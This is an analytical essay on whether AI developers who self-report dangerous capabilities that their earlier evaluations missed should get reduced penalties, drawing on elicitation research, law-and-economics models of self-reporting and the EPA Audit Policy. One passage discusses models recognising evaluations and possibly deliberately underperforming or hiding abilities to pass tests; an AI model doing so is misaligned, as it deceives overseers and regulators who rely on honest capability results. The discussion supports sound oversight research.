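# Leniency for AI developers who self-report capabilities their earlier tests missed

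## How capability tests miss abilities, and what a developer may then be liable for

Leniency is a reduced or waived penalty for an offender that reports its own violation and meets the authority's conditions. US environmental regulators, antitrust prosecutors and aviation authorities all run leniency programs. Leniency could now also apply to companies that build advanced AI models. A developer may test a model for dangerous abilities, tell a regulator that the model falls below a danger threshold, and find months later, through better testing, that it was above the threshold all along. Whether the law should be more lenient toward a developer that reports this depends a good deal on what kind of mistake it is and how it happens.

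Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. The ones that matter here look for dangerous abilities, mainly helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A common cyber evaluation gives the model "capture the flag" tasks, in which it must break into a prepared piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, and counts how often it succeeds. A threshold is the level of capability above which a law or a company's own policy imposes extra duties. Company policies came first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published safety policies and nine of them had set capability thresholds. Under its policy, for instance, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and promises not to deploy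 such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

Legislators have since tied legal duties to the same kind of result. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models more heavily if they have high-impact capabilities, as assessed with technical tools and methodologies, and classes them as models "with systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider can contest this by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk (the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). A test that misses an ability can therefore wrongly release a provider from these duties.

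### Why a test finds too little

A model that breaks into the software during a test has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded under a different set-up. Testers can draw out a model's abilities through methods such as better prompts, tools, further training and more attempts, a process called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, says that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

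A test can miss much of a model's ability if the software used to run the model is weak. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The benchmark tests general reasoning, but tests for dangerous capabilities can go wrong in the same way. The official test software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra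 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard software is a reasonable choice for ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, because it lets everyone compare companies on equal terms. But a regulator who wants to know what the model can do at its best needs the score obtained with the memory features.

Tests can also miss an ability by giving the model too few attempts. A model that solves a task once in twenty attempts will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time, so a tester who stops at ten will probably conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who can keep retrying has no reason to stop there. Testers also usually cap the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that the model may use on a task, which can hide abilities that need more time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones"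 that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested got through it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Leaving safeguards on during a test also lowers the score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, that block them, so a test of the finished product measures refusal and ability together. If someone later gets around the safeguards or steals the model, the ability remains without that protection. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that companies should report results both before and after safeguards. They found that most companies at the time reported only one or the other.

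A tester may also receive an early version of the model and miss abilities that a later version has. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. It finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and also broke through a second one, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

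The oddest cause is that models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which was which. Pick one transcript of each sort at random, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the evaluation as the more test-like of the two 89% of the time. The weakest models managed 76%, and guessing would give 50%. Being able to spot a test when asked is some way short of deliberately doing worse on one, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often models act on the suspicion. But a model that did so would make the result worthless, and the worry already has practical effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because it so often remarked that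 it was being tested. (That assessment concerned the model's conduct rather than its abilities.)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a "not found" result as evidence to be weighed. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure brings out the ability in a model that has it, and *q*₀ the chance that the procedure reports the ability in a model that lacks it. By Bayes' rule, a "not found" multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is zero, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. If *q*₁ is only 0.2, they fall to four fifths, and the tester has learned very little. The way to estimate *q*₁ is with a positive control, which applies the same procedure to a reference model known to have the ability and measures how often the ability shows up. Evaluators almost never publish that rate.

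### How much better elicitation adds

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an attacker with little money could improve an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. On 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students, the model solved 58% on a single attempt with the standard software. Using eight hours on one high-end graphics chip, which cost less than $36, the researchers tried five methods: repeated attempts, longer attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successful runs, and having the model redesign its own workflow. Success rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 80% of tasks. Rewriting the prompt helped most and took only one extra step per failure. Some of the gain comes simply from being allowed to try again, so the comparison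 slightly overstates the benefit of the more sophisticated methods. Much of the gain would disappear against a target that locks the attacker out after a few failures.

The model in that study was small and is now old. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did something similar with 12 leading models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They raised the token budget far above the usual one and let models submit answers again and again, sometimes telling them whether an answer was right and sometimes not. Their average gains on the five benchmarks where they tried both were these:

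| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 |
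| HealthBench (medicine) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The figures vary a lot from model to model (on FrontierMath the spread is nearly as large as the gain). In the right-hand column, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, but a person with no way to check the answers would not know which one to use. This matters less in hacking, since an attacker can see whether the break-in worked. On the study's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, where the researchers stopped.

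For cyber tasks, UK AISI also expresses the effect in human time. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did, so a test that was good enough for last year's model may badly understate what this year's can do. The evidence is thinner outside computing. UK AISI expects smaller gains where a model gets little feedback on its work, which probably includes a fair part of laboratory biology.

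### Missed abilities and new ones

A developer might report in March that its model lacks a dangerous ability, then find in September that the model has it. The March test may have missed an ability the model already had, or the ability may have come from later training or new tools. Only the first is a missed capability. A capability gained after the March test may well create duties from September onward. For example, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise to update their report on a model when its safety case no longer holds. But the March finding was true when the developer made it, so the developer needs no leniency for it.

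The obvious way to tell a missed ability from a new one is to run the September test on the March model. The developer can do this only if it has kept that model and a record of how it tested it. Without this rerun, a jump in scores is weak evidence that the earlier test missed something. For instance, the newer Mythos checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower does not show that the institute overlooked anything in April.

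It is harder to judge whether an earlier test missed an ability when the model has not changed but the software around it has. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a bug-finding system around a very small model and hid nine weaknesses in a test program. The full system found all nine. Without the parts they had written by hand, such as pattern detectors and a stock of ready-made exploits, the model triggered none and pointed to the right line of code for two. They conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the surrounding software and the test protocol together. On that view, a much higher score with a better system need not mean that the model "had" the ability before. The ARC-AGI-3 case looks different, because nobody supplied answers and the settings only let the model keep its own notes.

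A workable standard for what counts as a miss would depend on two things: whether the method that later revealed the ability already existed when the developer ran the original test, and whether that method drew on the model's own ability or brought the ability in from outside. If the method was available and the developer didn't use it, that suggests a miss. The Code of Practice is broadly consistent with this standard, since its signatories promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and what counts as state of the art depends on when the test was run. OpenAI says, in a policy quoted by METR, that it regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do. That is scientifically sensible, but as a legal position it would favor developers, because a developer that never claims to have found a model's limit can hardly be shown to be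 wrong when the limit proves higher.

### What the developer may have done wrong

A hypothetical developer must add safeguards and notify a regulator if its model solves 20% of a set of hard cyber tasks. In March it allows 2 million tokens per attempt, measures 5%, reports that the model is below the threshold and releases it. In September it allows 50 million tokens per attempt, and the same model solves 30%. The two scores come from an illustration in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* of how a larger token budget could push a model over a threshold.

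For six months, then, the developer has gone without safeguards that it owed. This failure to meet the extra duties is the most serious of the possible wrongs, because it is the one that exposed other people to danger, and it happened whatever the developer believed. The notification is late too, or may be. If the clock starts when the model crosses the threshold, every missed capability brings a late notice with it. If it starts when the developer learns of the crossing, a quick report in September is on time. (The EU's rule, with its two-week limit, refers to both moments.)

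The March test may itself be a violation if the law or a code sets a testing standard that 2 million tokens did not meet. An inadequate test would breach that standard even if the model is harmless, just as an unlicensed driver commits an offense without hitting anyone. The developer also told the regulator something untrue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But according to a California State Assembly analysis, it exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

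That exemption has two conditions, which together sort misses by fault. An innocent miss meets both. For example, a developer tests a model in March with the best methods available, perhaps including a positive control, and in September a technique that did not exist in March brings out the ability. A developer could also meet both conditions when a model deliberately hid its ability, at least if the developer had looked for signs of hiding.

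In a careless miss, the developer believed what it said but had no good reason to, because it skipped better methods that were available. Cost is not much of an excuse. UK AISI paid about $10 on average for a run at 50 million tokens, so 71 tasks with five attempts each would cost roughly $3,600. Staff time and further training of the model would add to that, perhaps by a lot. Still, according to slides from a Stanford CS224R (2026) course, the typical budget for safety evaluations is under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. What counts as careless also changes over time. Until about November 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, so a small budget was reasonable then but became a poor choice within months. Wei and colleagues note that US tort law may hold developers liable for modifications they could have foreseen, which would make it hard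 to excuse overlooking a $36 improvement.

A miss is knowing if the developer reported a low score after seeing a higher one, or after seeing that scores were still rising when it stopped the test. Some outsiders already suspect developers of this. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a commentary on GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that small token budgets make a model look unthreatening enough to release, but it relies on the shape of a published chart and offers no evidence of intent. A threshold that doesn't specify a token budget invites this suspicion, because the developer then chooses the budget that determines its own duties. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has publicly asked at what budget safety evaluations should be run, and argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic heavy use. A third kind of developer, between the careless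 and the knowing, never runs a bigger test because it has a fair idea of what the test would show.

Outsiders see much the same thing in all these cases, a low score in March and a high one in September. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for testing too weakly and publishing too little for anyone else to judge how weak the tests are. The developer has the test records, the model without its safeguards, and the curve showing whether scores were still rising. It will often be the only party that knows an ability was missed, and it may not report the miss if regulators punish self-reported misses in full. But the developer also decided how hard to test in March, and reducing penalties for later self-reports could encourage weaker testing. Should a developer that reports its own miss face a smaller penalty than one whose miss is caught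 by somebody else?

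## How a reduced penalty changes the decision to look and the decision to report

Economists who study law enforcement have mostly favored a smaller penalty for offenders who report themselves, because each report saves the authority the work of finding the offense. But a developer first has to decide whether to run new tests that might reveal a missed capability (the decision to look), and then whether to disclose what the tests reveal (the decision to report). The early theory of self-reporting deals only with the decision to report. A reduction in the penalty large enough to make a developer report what it knows may still leave it better off not looking.

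### Paying the expected fine for certain

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start with a person who can gain from a harmful act. An authority examines people with probability *p* and fines each offender it finds *s*, so the person goes ahead if the gain exceeds the expected fine, *ps*. Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders report themselves and pay *ps* for certain. If the fine is $100 million and the chance of detection is 20%, an offender who reports pays $20 million, a discount of 80%. Reporting costs no more on average than keeping quiet, so offenders report. The expected fine for breaking the law is unchanged, so the same people break it. But the authority no longer has to examine those who came forward, and offenders who dislike risk avoid an uncertain fine.

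The discount in this scheme is 1 − *p*, so its proper size depends on how likely the authority was to find out anyway. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a suspect who confesses should get a larger reduction the less evidence the police already have. They also find that the authority should make the penalty for silence as high as it can, since almost nobody will incur it. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the US environmental regulator's audit policy, finds that self-policing reduces inspection costs but cannot eliminate them, because firms need a credible threat of inspection.

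*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) identifies another benefit of self-reporting, which probably matters more for dangerous capabilities than the saving on inspections. A firm that reports a spill can clean it up straight away, while a firm that keeps quiet cleans up only if the authority catches it. Similarly, a developer that discovers in September that its March tests missed a capability can add safeguards at once if it reports. If it doesn't, the model stays exposed until somebody outside notices.

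Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but mention in their closing remarks that this is not always so. They give the example of a firm that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Most developers with a missed capability are in the same position, at least at first.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

The law usually holds a company liable for its employees' offenses however hard it tried to prevent them. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this rule can punish a company for investigating itself. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a securities firm that could record its brokers' phone calls, followed by a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities catch each with probability 1/5,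 so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the firm now holds evidence against them, and the chance of detection rises to 1/2. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because a firm that monitors would still expect to pay 1.5 times as much in fines as one that doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that firms are right to worry about this. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) cites a study by Rebecca Files of companies that corrected their published accounts. The study found that those that reported themselves to the US securities regulator were significantly more likely to be sanctioned.

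An AI developer gains even less from looking. Monitoring deters two of the five employees, but testing a model doesn't change the abilities it already has. Testing therefore raises the developer's risk of a penalty without reducing offenses, except that the developer can now stop the violation from continuing.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the size of the penalty depend on whether a firm met its duties to monitor, investigate and report. A firm that met them would pay much less than one that didn't, but it would still pay something, so that it has a reason to prevent offenses. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will sometimes get this wrong, but think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

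*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) comes closer to the developer's problem because it studies a firm looking for facts about itself, with no guilty employee involved. Environmental rules are so technical that a company often can't tell whether it complies without an audit. The Coors brewery in Colorado learned from a costly review that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors's disclosure, without which it would never have known about the emissions.

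Invented figures can illustrate Pfaff and Sanchirico's argument. Suppose a leak does $100 million of harm. The regulator finds it half the time if the company has audited itself, since audits leave a paper trail, and a quarter of the time if it hasn't. With a $200 million fine, a company that has audited expects to pay $100 million, exactly the harm, so it will repair the leak whenever that costs less. But a company that never audits expects to pay only $50 million. It therefore undervalues finding a leak that it could repair, and if the leak is too expensive to repair, finding it doubles the expected fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine companies more for not looking. If the fine were $400 million for companies that never audited and $200 million for those that did, both would expect to pay $100 million, so skipping the audit would no longer lower the expected fine.

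The regulator usually can't see whether a company has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on something it can see, such as how it found the violation. In their example, the regulator detects 30% of violators that audited and 15% of those that didn't. Among the violators it detects, it finds a revealing internal document at 70% of those that audited and 20% of those that didn't. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, both kinds of company face an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the calculation works only with one and a third.) The equivalent for a developer would be a lower fine if an inspection turns up logs of serious testing. Another option is to add a surcharge for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known about it,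 but the regulator would then need to know what fixing costs.

Leniency for self-reports is also on their list. A company that has never looked has nothing to disclose, so a lower penalty for disclosure indirectly rewards looking. But the regulator has to trust the report. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose a mild violation, hoping the regulator will then leave it alone and miss a serious one. A developer could do much the same by reporting that its model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks while saying nothing about biology.

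### Both decisions in one model

A simple model can show how large the discount has to be. Let *F* be the ordinary fine for a missed capability and *d* the share of it that the regulator waives for a self-report. Let *C* be the cost of the duties that follow a finding, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release, and *p* the chance of outside detection. If an outsider exposes a developer that knew and kept quiet, the developer pays a larger fine *K* in place of *F*. A developer that already knows about a missed capability reports it if

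(1 − *d*)*F* + *C* < *p*(*K* + *C*).

A developer that doesn't know has to pay *T* for new tests, which have a chance *q* of revealing a missed capability. Assuming it would report whatever it found, it looks if

*T* + *q*((1 − *d*)*F* + *C*) < *qp*(*F* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the cost of not looking. The developer pays only if a missed capability exists and an outsider finds it, and even then it pays only the ordinary fine, because it concealed nothing.

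Suppose that, in millions of dollars, *F* = 100, *C* = 10, *T* = 0.5 and *K* = 300, with *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2. These figures are for illustration and nobody has estimated them. The developer's expected costs are then:

| Discount | Knows and reports | Knows and conceals | Looks for a miss | Does not look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 62 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 48% | 62 | 62 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 35 | 62 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
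| 80% | 30 | 62 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 93% | 17 | 62 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 62 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

(With no discount, a developer that looked would conceal what it found, and the 6.7 reflects this.)

Without a discount on the penalty, a developer that knows its tests missed a capability conceals it, because reporting costs 110 and concealing costs 62. Reporting becomes cheaper than concealing at any discount above 48%, and at 75% it costs only 35. But even at 75%, a developer that doesn't know whether its tests missed anything has no reason to find out, because looking costs 4.0 and not looking costs 2.2.

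Kaplow and Shavell's rule, that a reporter should pay the expected fine, gives a discount of 80% if one applies it to the ordinary fine. That isn't enough either, because looking still costs 3.5 against 2.2. Of the difference of 1.3, the tests account for 0.5. The other 0.8 comes from the duties. A developer that reports bears the full 10 for certain, while one that stays ignorant bears it only a fifth of the time, so a finding costs it 8 more, and there is a one in ten chance of a finding. Rearranging the condition for looking gives

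(1 − *d*)*F* < *pF* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *T*/*q*,

which with these numbers is 20 − 8 − 5 = 7. The reduced fine must be below $7 million, so the discount must be above 93%.

Looking isn't worth it for a developer, even if the regulator waives the whole fine, when the duties cost more than about $19 million or the chance of finding anything is below about 4%. Duties could easily cost $19 million if they delay the release of a leading model. UK AISI's larger cyber runs cost only thousands of dollars, so *T* may be well below half a million dollars, but even free tests would lower the required discount only to 88%.

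A developer that strongly suspects it missed something has even more reason not to look. If *q* is 0.5 instead of 0.1, looking costs 18 with a 75% discount and not looking costs 11, so the gap grows from 1.8 to 7. This developer is more at fault than a careless one but less than one that knew. A regulator could treat its deliberate ignorance as knowledge and charge *K*. Not looking would then cost 31, and the developer would look. But the regulator would have to prove what the developer suspected, which is hard if nobody wrote it down.

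Raising the chance of outside detection works better than raising the fine. If *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.4, not looking costs 4.4, and a 75% discount is enough. At that discount, a larger fine for everyone would make things worse, because a developer that reports pays a quarter of the fine while one that doesn't know expects to pay a fifth. A larger *K* doesn't help either. Without a discount, a developer that knows would report if *K* were above $540 million, but looking would then cost 11.5, and few developers would want to know. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine only for developers that didn't look, which does work. At a 75% discount, that fine would have to be above $190 million instead of $100 million. Regulators may find this easier to apply to AI than to pollution, since test logs and token budgets show fairly well how hard a developer looked.

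Employees are one source of outside detection. In Angelucci and Han's model of a firm and its employees, an authority can deter more misconduct without extra audits by promising employees who report themselves a smaller sanction than the one they would expect if they stayed silent. Members of a price-fixing cartel also have to fear that another member will confess first, but a developer that misjudged its own model usually has no partner who could do so.

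The model also shows that a flat discount is wasted on a developer that would report without it. With a 75% discount, a developer that knows about the capability reports if the chance of outside detection is above about 11%. With no discount, it reports once the chance passes about 35%, so the discount changes its decision only between those two figures. If a developer learns in September that an outside evaluator is about to publish, its chance of detection is well above 35%, and a regulator that gives it the discount forgoes $75 million for a report it would have received anyway. This kind of strategic disclosure is why Kaplow and Shavell want the reduction to shrink as evidence accumulates.

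### Does a discount make a careless first test cheaper?

A developer that expects a reduced penalty for reporting a missed capability later may test less thoroughly now. The legal scholar David Dana made this objection to environmental leniency in 1996, arguing that immunity for violations found in self-audits would weaken firms' incentives to prevent them. Pfaff and Sanchirico reply that a regulator can encourage audits by raising fines for firms that don't do them, which leaves the incentive to prevent violations intact. They point out that Dana ended up favoring higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) models a regulator that goes easier on self-policing firms in future enforcement, and finds that this leads to more audits and more disclosure of accidental violations. It also finds that, under reasonable conditions,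 firms may police themselves instead of deliberately complying, and the environment can end up worse off.

Whether this happens to AI developers depends on what a careful first test costs. Suppose it costs $2 million more than a careless one and has the same 10% chance of revealing the ability before release. If it does reveal the ability, the developer pays for the duties but owes no fine, so the expected cost of the careful test is $3.0 million. A careless developer that will never learn of its miss expects to pay $2.2 million, so it is careless with or without leniency, at least until the discount passes 93% and it starts to look for missed abilities.

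The discount matters to a developer that expects to discover the missed capability anyway, perhaps because it will run better tests on its next model and try them on the old one too. For that developer, a careless first test costs 6.2 with no discount, 3.5 with a 75% discount and 1.7 with a 93% discount. It tests carefully with no discount or a 75% discount, but carelessly at 93%. Dana's objection is therefore right about very large discounts, which are the ones needed to make anybody look.

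Delay can also be profitable. Suppose the careful test costs the same in March as in September, and the developer earns extra money by selling the model without safeguards in between. Testing carelessly and reporting later is more profitable if that extra money exceeds the reduced fine, which is $25 million at a 75% discount and $7 million at 93%. The regulator can prevent this by taking back the gain on top of the reduced fine.

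If only developers whose first test was reasonable got the discount, a developer that knew its March test was careless would face 110 for reporting and 62 for concealing, so it would conceal. The regulator would then lose the reports of careless misses, which may well be most of the reports. Arlen and Kraakman's approach of rewarding each duty separately does better. A 50% discount for reporting alone makes reporting cost 60, just under the 62 for concealing, while a developer that also tested properly in March could get 95%. Being careless and reporting later then costs 6.0 in March terms, twice the cost of the careful test. The weak point is deciding who tested properly. Arlen (2012) warns that it's difficult to tell a genuine compliance program from a cosmetic one, and a developer could run many tests without trying very hard on any of them. Still, the small amount of field evidence on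 US environmental law favors limits on leniency, since Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and sweeping immunity raised it.

### What the model leaves out

The regulator's discount doesn't limit what others can claim from the developer. Companies that resist environmental audits fear private lawsuits as well as official fines, and a self-report can give plaintiffs the evidence they need. A lawsuit that follows any disclosure can be modeled in the same way as the duties. If it costs the developer another $10 million, looking isn't worthwhile even with a full waiver. A leniency rule that doesn't address private claims could fail for this reason alone.

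Reputation could push either way. Customers and investors may punish a developer that announces a mistake, which would work like a lawsuit. But they may punish it more if a rival or a journalist reveals the mistake. At a 75% discount, looking would pay only if outside exposure did over $90 million more damage than self-reporting. That is possible for a company whose customers buy from it because they think it is careful, and less likely for one that competes mainly on price.

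The model also treats the developer as a single decision-maker that minimizes its costs. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) criticizes the classical theory of deterrence for a similar assumption, that people act in their own narrow self-interest. Some of the staff who test AI models took the job because they want to know what the models can do, and they may look even when looking raises the developer's expected costs. Developers also have commercial reasons to draw out an AI model's abilities, as OpenAI did when it tripled its puzzle-game score. These motives will reveal some missed capabilities even without a reduced penalty, but developers have little commercial reason to find out how well an AI model helps with a biological weapon.

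The model's largest omission is the harm to people other than the developer. Fines only move money from the developer to the state, so society's cost of looking is the tests plus a one in ten chance of having to pay for the duties, which comes to $1.5 million. If nobody outside the developer would otherwise notice the ability, new tests are worth that cost whenever leaving it without safeguards would cause more than $15 million in expected harm. Even then, a developer offered a 75% discount would not run them.

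## The EPA Audit Policy

Under its Audit Policy, in place since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cuts the punitive part of a penalty by 75% for a company that reports its own violation of environmental law. EPA waives the punitive part if the company found the violation through a systematic search. By 2020, more than 10,000 companies and other organizations had disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities under the policy and its variants for small businesses and new owners, according to EPA (2021). Researchers have compared some of these disclosures with the violations that inspectors found, and have looked at what happened to the facilities afterwards. They have learned a fair amount about who reports and what they report, but much less about whether the discount makes companies search harder for violations.

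### From audit privileges to a discount

EPA began encouraging companies to audit themselves in the 1980s, and in 1986 it promised not to routinely request their audit reports. Companies wanted more protection, because several of them, including the Coors brewery, had reported problems they found themselves and then faced fines. States responded first. Oregon passed a law protecting audits in 1993, and *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004) lists 26 states that had such laws by August 2001. Some of these laws create a privilege, which keeps audit documents out of court. Others grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects, and most of the 26 states did both.

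EPA has opposed both privilege and immunity laws. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) objects to a privilege because an audit report may contain the cause of a violation, the extent of the harm and the steps needed to prevent another one, and a privilege hides this information from prosecutors and the people harmed. Immunity prevents a state from imposing a penalty that fits the offense.

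EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. EPA published an interim version in April 1995 and the final version that December. A revision in 2000 kept the structure but gave companies 21 days to disclose a violation instead of 10. In 2008 EPA added more generous terms for companies that buy a facility and report violations inherited from the previous owner. It moved most disclosures to an online portal in 2015 and replaced three older guidance documents with a single one in 2021.

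The Audit Policy is guidance for settling cases, and EPA has never made it a regulation. Some companies asked for a regulation, but EPA declined in 2000, partly because a policy is easier to amend. Without a regulation, EPA can depart from the policy in a particular case or change it without notice, and a company can't go to court to claim the discount. A company deciding whether to audit therefore has to treat a promised 100% waiver as somewhat less than certain.

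### What EPA waives and what it keeps

A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts. The economic benefit part takes back what the company gained by breaking the law, for example the money it saved by not installing a filter. The rest, called the gravity part, is the punishment. The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity part.

The two parts of a penalty can differ greatly in size. The telephone company GTE failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 of its sites. Pfaff and Sanchirico report that the economic benefit part was $52,264 and the gravity part $2.38 million. Because GTE had reported itself, EPA excused it from the gravity part, which was 98% of the total.

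EPA sets nine conditions for a full waiver. A company that meets all of them except the first, systematic discovery, gets a 75% discount. EPA limits the full waiver to companies that audit themselves or run a compliance management system because it thinks these practices find and prevent violations. It offers the 75% discount so that other companies will come forward too. Most of the full discount therefore rewards reporting, and the last 25 points reward looking for violations. This is close to Arlen and Kraakman's idea of rewarding each duty separately. The extra 25 points could well matter, because in the previous section's worked example only a discount above 93% made a company look.

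EPA reserves the right to collect the economic benefit even from a company that meets all nine conditions, although it can waive an insignificant amount. EPA reasons that companies that expect to lose the gain have a reason to comply on time, and that companies that obey the law shouldn't have to compete with rivals that saved money by breaking it. Taking back the gain also removes most of the profit from being careless now and confessing later. But it makes auditing less attractive, because a company that audits itself and reports a violation can expect to lose the benefit, while one that never audits loses it only if EPA catches the violation.

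Pfaff and Sanchirico work out how this affects the decision to report. Let *F* be the total penalty, *x* the gravity share of it and *p* the chance that EPA finds the violation anyway. If EPA waives the whole gravity share, a company that reports pays (1 − *x*)*F*, and one that keeps quiet expects to pay *pF*. Reporting is therefore cheaper if *x* > 1 − *p*, whatever the size of the penalty. GTE's gravity share was 98%, so reporting was worthwhile if it thought the chance of detection was above about 2%. A company that had saved a lot of money by not replacing its pollution controls might have a gravity share of one third, and would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above two thirds.

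With the 75% discount, the condition becomes 0.75*x* > 1 − *p*, so no company would report if the chance of detection were below 25%, even one that gained nothing from the violation. The calculation leaves out any extra penalty for hiding a known violation.

### The nine conditions

| Condition | What EPA requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Systematic discovery | The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system |
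| 2. Voluntary discovery | No law, permit, order or settlement required the monitoring that revealed the violation |
| 3. Prompt disclosure | The company tells EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law demands it |
| 4. Independence | The company discloses before an inspection, an information request, notice of a citizen suit, a third party's complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before a regulator is about to find the violation |
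| 5. Correction | The company corrects the violation within 60 days of discovery and remedies any harm |
| 6. Prevention | The company agrees in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| 7. No repeat violations | The same or a closely related violation has not occurred at the facility in the past 3 years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past 5 |
| 8. Excluded violations | The violation caused no serious actual harm, could not have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement |
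| 9. Cooperation | The company gives EPA the information it needs to decide whether the policy applies |

The 21 days begin as soon as anyone who works for the facility or acts on its behalf has an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that there may have been a violation. EPA asks what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, whatever the employee actually thought. An engineer who sees odd readings and ignores them can therefore start the 21 days without anyone noticing. EPA advises companies in doubt to disclose and let the regulator decide. A company can withdraw a disclosure that turns out to be mistaken, though EPA keeps a record of it. The rule makes it risky for a company to keep quiet about a suspected violation, but does nothing to stop a company from avoiding information that would make it suspect one.

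A short deadline can also discourage large audits, because a company reviewing fifty sites may discover violations faster than it can write them up. In 2000 EPA said it would ordinarily extend the 21-day deadline for such a company if it and the agency had agreed beforehand on the audit's scope and timing. By 2021 EPA had stopped making these agreements under the general policy and made them only with new owners.

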